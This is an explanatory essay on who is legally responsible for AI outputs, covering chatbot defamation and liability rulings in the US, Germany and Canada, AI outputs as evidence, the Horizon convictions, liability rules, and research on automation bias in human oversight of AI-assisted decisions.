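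The court decided that the provisions weren't the kind of general rule it could review in such a case, and that the members of parliament lacked standing to bring a dispute about the powers of state bodies. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* stresses that the ruling did not confirm that Diella's appointment was constitutional. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

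ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency that had developed Diella was under investigation over alleged tender-rigging. The allegations are unproven and don't show that Diella's outputs were corrupt. But they expose a weakness in Rama's argument, because the people who build the software, configure it and choose its data may have relatives to favour, even though the software has none. That month Rama told the United Nations that his government had created Diella to make the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

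By the court's reasoning, a company that lost a tender in which officials had used Diella could complain to the authority that awarded the contract. To argue its case, the company would need to know what the software contributed and who checked it. When DW looked into this in October 2025, the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision. This is a public accountability gap, but it doesn't come from a machine that learns in unpredictable ways, and the government could largely close it by publishing the information.

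## In law, whose statement is an AI output?

Albania's Constitutional Court had to decide who holds the powers of a virtual minister. Other courts have mostly faced a simpler dispute, in which an AI output contains something false and the person harmed or a consumer group sues whoever runs the system. Courts in Germany and Canada have usually treated the output as the operator's own statement, but a judge in the US state of Georgia ruled for the developer, partly because the only person who received the output had good reason not to believe it.

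### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group on whose board he sat. ChatGPT falsely said the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 the judge ruled against him without a trial.

According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a statement is defamatory in Georgia only if people could reasonably understand it as describing "actual facts" about the claimant. The judge asked how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the summary. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, ChatGPT had displayed warnings to Riehl that it couldn't open the document he had linked to, and that the lawsuit was too recent for it to have information about. OpenAI's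 terms of use also warned of inaccurate outputs. Riehl had a copy of the real complaint, knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses", and found within about ninety minutes that the accusation was false.

Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* recounts that OpenAI had also suggested a much broader argument, that outputs can never be factual assertions because they are "probabilistic". The ruling depends instead on what Riehl knew, so it leaves open what happens when a reader believes the output. Walters had objected, in a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), that OpenAI was like a neighbourhood gossip who starts by admitting that the story may not be true. This is a good objection to the terms of use, which cover every output alike and so don't help a reader identify which ones to doubt, but it is weaker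 against the warnings about this particular lawsuit.

Walters would have lost even if he had won this point. He also had to prove that OpenAI was at fault, and according to the extracts in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. The judge refused to hold that releasing a system known to make mistakes is negligent in itself, because developers would then be liable for every error, however careful they had been. As a public figure, Walters had to meet the still harder test of "actual malice" by proving that OpenAI knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. He also admitted that he had suffered no loss.

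A lawsuit against Google in Minnesota may show how much depended on Riehl's knowledge. The solar company Wolf River Electric alleges that an AI Overview, the generated summary above Google's search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued it. According to Quinn Emanuel, the company says customers cancelled contracts and is claiming at least $110 million. Readers of the summary had no special reason to doubt it, and it cited sources. A federal court sent the case back to the state courts in January 2026.

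### Grok and Google in German courts

In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI to stop spreading a false claim that its chatbot Grok had posted on X. The post said that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact, which relies on private donations. The judges saw no sign that users of X discount a factual claim because a chatbot wrote it, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*. Grok had described its statements as based on facts, which would make users trust them more. The judges held that xAI had adopted the claim as its own by presenting it on an account it ran. The case is a modest precedent, because xAI did not try to prove the claim true and the order was provisional. heise's *LG Hamburg* reported at the time that the main proceedings were still pending.

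A Munich judgment of 28 May 2026 gives much fuller reasons. Google's AI Overviews had linked two local publishers to fraud and subscription traps by mixing in information about unrelated companies. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, as an ordinary search does, and had to act only when someone reported an obvious legal violation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice gave search engines this protection in 2018 because they can't check the whole web in advance.

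The Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) held that the AI overviews were Google's own content. The overviews began by answering "Yes" to a search about fraud, grouped the material under their own headings, and ended with advice. Most importantly, they contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court held that the reasons for protecting ordinary search results didn't apply, because only Google could influence the algorithms and it could compare an overview with its sources.

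The judges also considered whom the victims could sue if the statement were not treated as Google's. The publishers couldn't sue the linked websites over claims those websites had never made. If Google had to act only on obvious breaches, victims of less obvious ones might have nobody to sue. The judges avoided this gap, which resembles the one Löhr describes, by attributing the statement to the company that offered the system.

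Google's lawyers also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that people are normally liable for a false statement even if a reader could have discovered it was false. They compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which many people read without opening the paper. The overview made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that overviews would be much less useful if users had to check every link. TCI's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* notes that overviews now end with a small grey warning about mistakes, but doubts that the warning is prominent enough to help Google.

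The Munich judges did not decide whether Google's duty to check begins only when someone complains, because the publishers had already complained. In another Hamburg case from September 2025, about invented customer criticism of a company, the judges also attributed an overview to Google. But they required Google to act only once the victim had given concrete proof that the claim was false, according to etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026). The false claim could therefore stay online for weeks.

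Google announced an appeal against the Munich ruling but then settled, so no higher court decided the question (Search Engine Journal, *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*). In September 2026 the Aachen Regional Court followed the Munich reasoning in a case about AI Mode, a part of Google's search that generates whole answers. AI Mode had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the doctor complained the day he found out and that Google declined to act. The Aachen order is provisional, and Google can challenge it.

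In a trademark dispute about perfumes in June 2026, a Berlin court instead treated AI Overviews as a new format for search results, not as Google's own statements. But Search Engine Journal points out that the overviews in that case accurately repeated what other websites had published, whereas the Munich and Aachen outputs contained connections found in no source. The courts described the product in conflicting ways, even if each outcome can be defended on its facts.

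### Chatbots on company websites

The best-known chatbot ruling came in a Canadian small claims case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply within 90 days of buying his ticket. Another page on the website, which the chatbot had linked to, ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused the discount.

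British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Air Canada had been negligent and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had denied liability for what its chatbot told him. The tribunal read this as, in effect, a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "remarkable". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and Moffatt had no reason to think it was less reliable than the rest of the site.

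The Higher Regional Court of Hamm reached a similar result on 12 May 2026. Aesthetify, a German cosmetic medicine company run by two doctors, had a chatbot on its website that gave the doctors specialist titles they didn't hold. A consumer association sued under the law on unfair competition. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the judges would have held Aesthetify responsible even if the chatbot had been programmed only with correct data. The judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the question was new, and the ruling was not yet final in June 2026.

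In *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), DLA Piper says these two decisions may show a trend towards strict liability (liability without fault) for what chatbots tell consumers on a company's own website. Strict liability would go further than the Canadian ruling, which held the airline liable because it had failed to take reasonable care.

### Why the results differ

| Case | Where the output appeared | Claim | Result |
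|---|---|---|---|
| Walters (Georgia, 2025) | Private chat with a journalist | Damages for defamation | OpenAI won |
| Campact (Hamburg, 324 O 461/25) | Public post on X | Order to stop a false claim | Provisional order against xAI |
| Google AI Overviews (Munich, 26 O 869/26) | Above search results | Order to stop false claims | Order against Google, later settled |
| Aesthetify (Hamm, 2026) | Company website | Order to stop misleading consumers | Order against the company, open to appeal |
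| Moffatt (British Columbia, 2024) | Company website | Damages for wrong information | Passenger won |

Much of the difference comes from what the claimants asked for. A German court can order someone to stop spreading a falsehood without finding that they were careless, so the Munich publishers didn't have to show that Google should have built a better system. Walters wanted compensation, so he had to prove both fault and harm. His loss therefore doesn't show that German judges would have rejected a request to stop ChatGPT from repeating the accusation.

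The clearest difference between the two cases is that Moffatt believed the chatbot's answer and bought tickets because of it, while Riehl doubted the accusation and soon disproved it. Air Canada was also answering a customer's question about its own fares, so it owed him more care than a general chatbot's developer may owe a stranger named in its output. The remedy can't fully explain the different outcomes, because Moffatt also wanted money and won. Public display can't explain them either, because his conversation with the chatbot was as private as Riehl's.

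Public display still matters where claimants have to prove harm to their reputation. English law, for example, requires serious harm, and the media law blog Inforrm suggests that a case like Walters's would struggle to meet that test if the only reader disbelieved the output. A false statement displayed above search results reaches many more people, most of whom won't have the real document to check it against.

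The Munich judges gave weight to control over the system rather than over each sentence. Nobody at Google chose the false claims. The Hamm judges' remark about correct data is consistent with this, because an operator that supplies accurate information can still be responsible for what its chatbot does with it.

None of the judges had to settle whether a chatbot can assert anything. Their usual approach is close to proxy assertion, in which the operator speaks through its chatbot. Under that approach, a benefits office would probably be legally responsible for the answers its website chatbot gives claimants, though claims against public bodies follow separate rules. These cases are less informative about an internal summary that no outsider sees, whose legal importance may become clear only when someone offers it as evidence.

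### Machine outputs as evidence

Courts restrict *hearsay*, a statement made outside court that a party uses to prove that its content is true. The usual reason is that nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker about what she saw, how well she remembers it or whether she was lying. The US Federal Rules of Evidence define a statement as a person's assertion, so text that AI software generates by itself generally falls outside the definition.

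In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man charged with illegally re-entering the country claimed that agents had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. Prosecutors used a Google Earth image with a marker at the recorded coordinates. The appeals court ruled that the marker wasn't hearsay, because the program, not a person, had placed it and so had made the relevant assertion. Butlin and Viebahn would deny that such a program can assert anything, but on their view the marker still wouldn't be hearsay, since no person made the statement.

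If a caseworker writes that the claimant never phoned, her note is hearsay, though courts admit many routine records under exceptions. If an assistant generates the same sentence, it may escape the hearsay rule altogether, even though nobody can cross-examine the assistant. That doesn't make the sentence reliable, and the other side can still challenge it on other grounds. The notes the assistant draws on may also be hearsay, because people wrote them. In English criminal law, when a machine's output depends on information from a person, the party relying on the output must prove that the information was accurate. Here, that would mean proving the call log was accurate, but not that the assistant had read it correctly.

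Under the proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, a machine's output offered without an expert witness would have to meet the standard for expert evidence if it was the kind of thing an expert would normally testify about. The party offering it would have to show that the output rested on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The federal judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. On the usual timetable, the rule couldn't take effect before December 2027.

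### The Post Office Horizon convictions

In England, a 1984 law required anyone who relied on computer records in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999, and courts went back to presuming that a computer had been working unless there was evidence that it hadn't.

The Post Office was then introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who ran many of these branches, had to make up any shortfall the accounts showed. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases based on Horizon data. Some went to prison. In 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon had created false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024.

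Both the presumption and the Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults contributed to the wrongful convictions. The failure to disclose made the presumption harder to displace, because a sub-postmaster needed evidence of a fault to do so, and the records that might have contained it belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing how criminal courts treat computer evidence.

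Horizon was an accounting system, so a false shortfall was clearly a malfunction. Working properly is harder to define for a language model. An assistant that invents a phone call may be running exactly as its developers built it, with no bug. A court could then be right to presume that the software was working, but that would hardly help it decide whether the call took place. The error rate on similar files would be more useful.

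### Who pays

A court that treats an output as a company's statement, or admits it as evidence, may still have to decide how several companies should share a loss. California's AB 316, passed in 2025, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". DLA Piper notes that defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. An operator can therefore still blame the supplier or the victim, as some mock jurors did when they had to reassign the AI system's share of the fault.

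Colorado postponed its broad 2024 AI law before it took effect, and in 2026 it provided for dividing fault between developers and deployers. Under such a division, a benefits office's supplier should bear more of the loss if it hid poor test results on phone records than if it published them. The office should bear more if it ignored published results than if it never received them.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can presume a defect if the company refuses, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and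 a defect is likely. An organisation that only uses the system isn't normally liable under these rules, but it may be if it substantially modifies the system and puts the modified version into service.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. A claimant who loses her benefits because an assistant left out a phone call would therefore have to rely on other law. A hospital patient injured because a similar assistant left an allergy out of her notes could sue its manufacturer without proving carelessness. She would still have to show that the assistant was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the manufacturer might reply that an occasional omission is not a defect in a product that is meant to be checked.

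## Does putting a human in charge of the decision solve the problem?

Manufacturers who say their product is meant to be checked assume that somebody will check it. Lawmakers and public offices often assume the same, and accept AI outputs in important decisions as long as a person has the final say. Experiments suggest that this person often misses the errors they are supposed to catch, though they can help the claimant in other ways.

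### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their outputs, override or stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, after a postponement that the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

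A caseworker who understands automation bias well enough to explain it to a new colleague could still succumb to it and miss the claimant's phone call. The supplier might also argue that an assistant that only summarises files does preparatory work, which the Act exempts in some circumstances. That argument would be weak in the benefits office, where the summary largely determines what the caseworker looks at.

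Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. According to FernUniversität in Hagen's *Automation Bias as a Legal Problem*, Article 22 does not cover systems that only support a human decision. But in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. Article 22 can therefore apply even when a person makes the final decision.

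In Britain, administrative law limits how far officials can let anyone else decide for them. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024) describes two ways an official who trusts a system blindly could break the law. She could *fetter* her discretion by binding herself to a rule, or to an in-house algorithm, without considering the case in front of her. She could also improperly delegate her discretion to the outside company that wrote the software.

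In a 1970 English case, a housing minister refused permission to dig for gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The court quashed the refusal because he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. A caseworker who stops a payment whenever the assistant's summary seems to count against it may be doing much the same, even though she signs the letters.

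But whether the claimant phoned in March is a question of fact, so the caseworker has little discretion to fetter. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, suggest other grounds that fit this case better. An official must take relevant considerations into account and make reasonable inquiries into the facts, and a caseworker who never opened the call log may have done neither. When they wrote, courts had not applied these principles to automation bias. A claimant who relied on them would also have trouble proving her case, because a signed decision looks the same whether or not the caseworker opened the log.

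### The case against relying on overseers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies on how governments use algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some stress that officials are free to disagree with the algorithm, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them assume abilities that people mostly lack. People accept bad advice and override good advice, and neither explanations nor training reliably helps them tell the two apart.

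His other objection is that oversight makes poor systems easier to adopt. Suppose the benefits office knows that its assistant leaves out phone calls. A manager can still defend buying it by saying that a caseworker makes every decision, and the supplier can say the same. If a claimant then loses her payments, both can blame the caseworker, who becomes the moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

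Green would put the burden on the institution instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. Walter (2023) similarly recommends, in relation to the AI Act, that nobody rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why the institution's own choices need this scrutiny. The scheme calculated welfare recipients' supposed debts to the government by averaging their income over time, which gives wrong results for people with irregular earnings. An official who checked the arithmetic on one notice would have found nothing wrong, because the error was in the method. According to Zerilli and colleagues, the courts found the scheme illegal, and the government had to compensate many of its victims.

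Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule. The dermatology physicians, for example, rarely gave up a right answer when the language model's sources didn't seem to support its contrary advice. People's ability to oversee an algorithm depends on whether they have a practical way to check its output, and many offices don't give them one. A report by the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, describes public managers turning to automation because they can't fill vacancies. An office that buys an AI assistant because it has too few caseworkers is unlikely to give those caseworkers enough time to check the assistant's output.

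Ruschemeier and Hondrich criticize the distinction between automated and human decisions. Legal systems rely on human decision-makers to ensure quality and fairness, but Ruschemeier and Hondrich argue that automation bias makes people unreliable for this. In earlier work, Ruschemeier (2023) pointed out that the law covers fully automated decisions but not decision support, although systems that support decisions on education or benefits affect many people. Suppose one office's software stops payments by itself, while in another office a caseworker approves each of the software's recommendations after ten seconds. Claimants at the two offices get nearly the same treatment, although the law covers only the first office's decisions.

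The distinction is still of some use, because the second office could give its caseworker more time, while the first has nobody in that role. But human involvement is a matter of degree, so a court would learn more by asking how much the output influenced the decision, as the judges did in the SCHUFA case, than by asking whether a person took part.

### What a reviewer can offer besides accuracy

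Defenders of human review can accept much of this and still argue that it has purposes besides catching errors. *Better Together*, an article on the AI Act, connects oversight with accountability, empathy and preventing discrimination. A claimant may want someone to listen to her explanation and give reasons for the decision, and to know whom to complain to. A reviewer can meet these needs even without being more accurate than the software.

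A caseworker can explain a decision only if she knows the file. If she has read only the summary, she can give only the reasons it contains. If she can't reverse the decision, a conversation with her may be kind, but it can't serve as an appeal. This defence of human review therefore also requires that she have time, access to the documents and authority, though it doesn't require her to spot every error unprompted.

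The timing of the review matters too. A caseworker who approves a decision before it takes effect usually sees the same file as the assistant and has no particular reason to doubt the line about March. An appeals officer who hears from the claimant that she rang on 3 April has new information and knows where to look in the call log. Review after a complaint should catch errors that routine approval misses, but it helps only people who complain, and by then the claimant may have missed her rent.

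None of this answers Green's second objection. Claimants' ability to appeal is a reason to have people hear appeals, but it doesn't justify buying an assistant that gives claimants more to appeal against.

### Warnings, training and a second person

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives figures for the early flight-simulator experiment on automation bias. Each of the 80 students had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its danger zone, and half of the students had an automated aid. The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while those without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

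The researchers had warned the students that the aid could fail. The students also underestimated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. They relied on it anyway, so a general warning, or even general distrust, may not lead people to check. Students with the aid still got more events right overall than students without it (89 against 84).

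A second experiment by the group tested three remedies: adding a partner, training people about automation bias, and prompting them to verify the aid's instructions. In the version published in 2000, pairs made as many of these errors as people working alone. Training reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed events that the aid hadn't announced. That is discouraging for the benefits office, because a phone call missing from a summary is like one of those events. A caseworker who knows about automation bias can reject a claim that looks wrong, but she has no cue to look for the missing call.

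Warnings may work better if they are specific. Zerilli and colleagues mention early evidence from simulated trials that judges rely less on a risk score when told how inaccurate such scores are. For the caseworker, the equivalent would be a note, next to a link to the call log, that the assistant leaves out one important call in twenty.

### Making people accountable

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability in another study published in 2000. People made fewer errors of both kinds when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This gives little reason to expect fewer errors in an office that holds its staff accountable mainly for the number of files they close.

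The effect was less clear among professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots accountable in a simulated flight and found no significant difference in performance between them and the other pilots. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that employers can make people more careful by telling them they will have to answer for mistakes.

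Accountability may matter most when a system is poor. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat, using an automated aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, unless they were accountable for their performance. The groups were small, so the result needs repeating.

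Accountability rules can also make deference worse, for example if the caseworker has to justify every departure from the assistant's summary but can accept it with one click. Radiologists could face similar pressure, since mock jurors judged them more harshly for missing something that an AI system had found. The caseworker's office could balance this by also asking her to explain a random sample of the cases where she agreed with the assistant, including which documents she opened.

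### Deciding first and stopping to think

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tried three designs. One made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations alone did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefits were greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

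The low ratings are a practical problem because an office that chooses software by surveying its staff may reject the design that would protect claimants best. Zerilli and colleagues note the same trade-off. Staff may also learn to get around the design, for example by typing any first answer in order to see the assistant's.

Evidence from language models is more recent but less direct. The dermatology physicians answered first and still gave up some right answers when the model contradicted them. The study had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so it is unclear whether those physicians would have given up more. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI support improved physicians' diagnoses whether it came before or after their own, which suggests that order matters less for average accuracy than one might hope. In the jury experiments, jurors blamed radiologists less when the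 radiologists had read the scan before seeing the AI's result, or when the jurors knew the AI's error rates, but the experiments didn't test whether these radiologists made fewer mistakes.

If the benefits office required a caseworker to form her own view before seeing the summary, she would have to read the whole sixty-page file, which the office bought the assistant to avoid. She could instead answer one question before the summary appears, such as whether the call log records any contact about March. That would take less time, but it would guard against only one known type of omission.

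Explanations have a mixed record. Kazim and Tomlinson describe research by Mary Dzindolet and others in which people stopped trusting an automated aid, even a reliable one, after seeing it make mistakes. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, people trusted it and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted. An explanation can therefore lead people to excuse a system's errors without helping them recognise the next one. A page number is more useful because the caseworker can check the system's output against that page.

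### Overseeing a discriminatory AI system

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports the largest of these experiments. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under a time limit and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

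A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "generic" AI system that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest got advice from a "fair" system that used neither. Both systems were statistical classifiers, not language models, and displayed the weight given to each characteristic. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

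People followed the fair and generic AI systems equally often. Without AI, they had favoured women over men. They no longer did so with the fair system, and with the generic one they discriminated against women. The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

That conclusion is sound, and the experiment is a severe test of both warnings and explanations, because the professionals could see the discrimination on the screen. But the payments gave them a reason to overlook it. The generic systems predicted performance better than the fair ones (about 91 per cent accuracy against 85), so someone who refused to discriminate could expect to earn less. The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals and found that they put their company's interests ahead of their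 own view of fairness. An employer that wants its staff to resist discriminatory recommendations therefore has to make clear that doing so is part of their job.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Even when a system graded one applicant two points above the other, people chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Since no group received the same advice from a person, the experiment can't show that people disliked algorithms in particular. It does show that advice can shift people's choices in the direction of its bias even when they ignore much of it.

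The professionals also had no information that the AI lacked, whereas real overseers may know things that aren't in the data. When people have nothing to add, letting them override a system can make decisions worse. Zerilli and colleagues recommend barring staff from changing a system's outputs on the parts of a task where it clearly performs better than people. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with Article 14, which requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to override them, and with the rule against fettering.

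The conflict is smaller if the office divides the work sensibly. Software can add up payslips, and a caseworker who disagrees with the total should correct the inputs instead of typing in a different sum. She should judge whether a late report was excusable. Summarising the file is harder to assign, because the assistant has to select the facts worth mentioning.

### What an office could measure

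An office can find out whether its own reviewers catch errors. The easiest figure to collect is the *override rate*, the share of recommendations that staff reject, but by itself it shows very little:

override rate = w × (share of wrong recommendations rejected) + (1 − w) × (share of right recommendations rejected)

w is the share of wrong recommendations. Suppose the assistant recommends whether to stop or continue each of 1,000 payments and gets 100 of them wrong.

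| Caseworker | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Override rate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 100 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 10% | 0 |
| Rejects at random | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 10% | 180 |
| Accepts everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 0% | 100 |

The first two caseworkers have the same override rate, yet one makes no wrong decisions and the other makes more of them than she would have by accepting all the assistant's advice. A rate near zero is still a warning sign if the office knows from other evidence that the assistant makes mistakes. An override target would be a bad idea because staff could meet it by rejecting good advice.

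Planted errors are more informative. The office could take copies of closed files, insert mistakes into the summaries, and ask caseworkers to decide the cases as usual. No claimant would be at risk, because the decisions wouldn't take effect. Airport security services do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage.

The test should include omissions as well as false statements. If caseworkers catch 24 of 30 planted false statements but only 6 of 30 phone calls left out of the summaries, the overall rate of 50 per cent would hide how often they miss an omission. Other caseworkers should decide the same cases from the full files, without summaries. If they find 27 of the 30 calls, the summaries caused most of the first group's misses. If they find only 8, the staff need help with phone records whether or not the office keeps the assistant.

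A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors staff catch. If they catch 45 of 60, the true rate could plausibly be from about 63 to 84 per cent. The rate in daily work may be lower, because staff who know about the test are likely to look harder, and errors in real files will probably be rarer and easier to miss.

Time per case can show that a caseworker didn't review a file, since nobody reads sixty pages in forty seconds. But spending twenty minutes on the file doesn't prove that she read it, because she may have been on the phone. The Los Angeles caseworkers accepted many wrong suggestions without working noticeably faster. Records of which documents a caseworker opened are better evidence, although an office that collects them should tell its staff what they are for. Time per case can also show whether the office has assigned more reading than its staff have time for.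 At a minute a page, forty files of sixty pages would take forty hours to read.

The office can also check whether sources stay attached to claims. It could pick a hundred factual statements from decision letters and try to trace each one to a supporting document. A link may disappear when someone copies a line from the summary into the decision form, or later into a letter. If a tenth of the remaining links disappear at each of four steps, about two thirds are left.

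FernUniversität in Hagen's *Automation Bias als Rechtsproblem* treats verifiability as the minimum requirement for human oversight. Whether people can verify an output depends on how hard the system makes it, their ability, and their working conditions, and the researchers hold that strength in one of these can't make up for weakness in another. For example, accurate page links don't help a caseworker who has no time to click on them. Links also can't point to something the summary leaves out, so every summary would need a link to the call log, even if it doesn't mention a call.

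If the tests go badly, the office could withdraw the assistant, as West Midlands Police did with Copilot for a time, or keep it and limit its use. Staff could use it to find documents but not to establish that something never happened. The office could also write to the claimant before stopping her payment, tell her that it has no record of her reporting her March income, and ask whether that is right, since she knows whether she phoned and hasn't read the assistant's summary.
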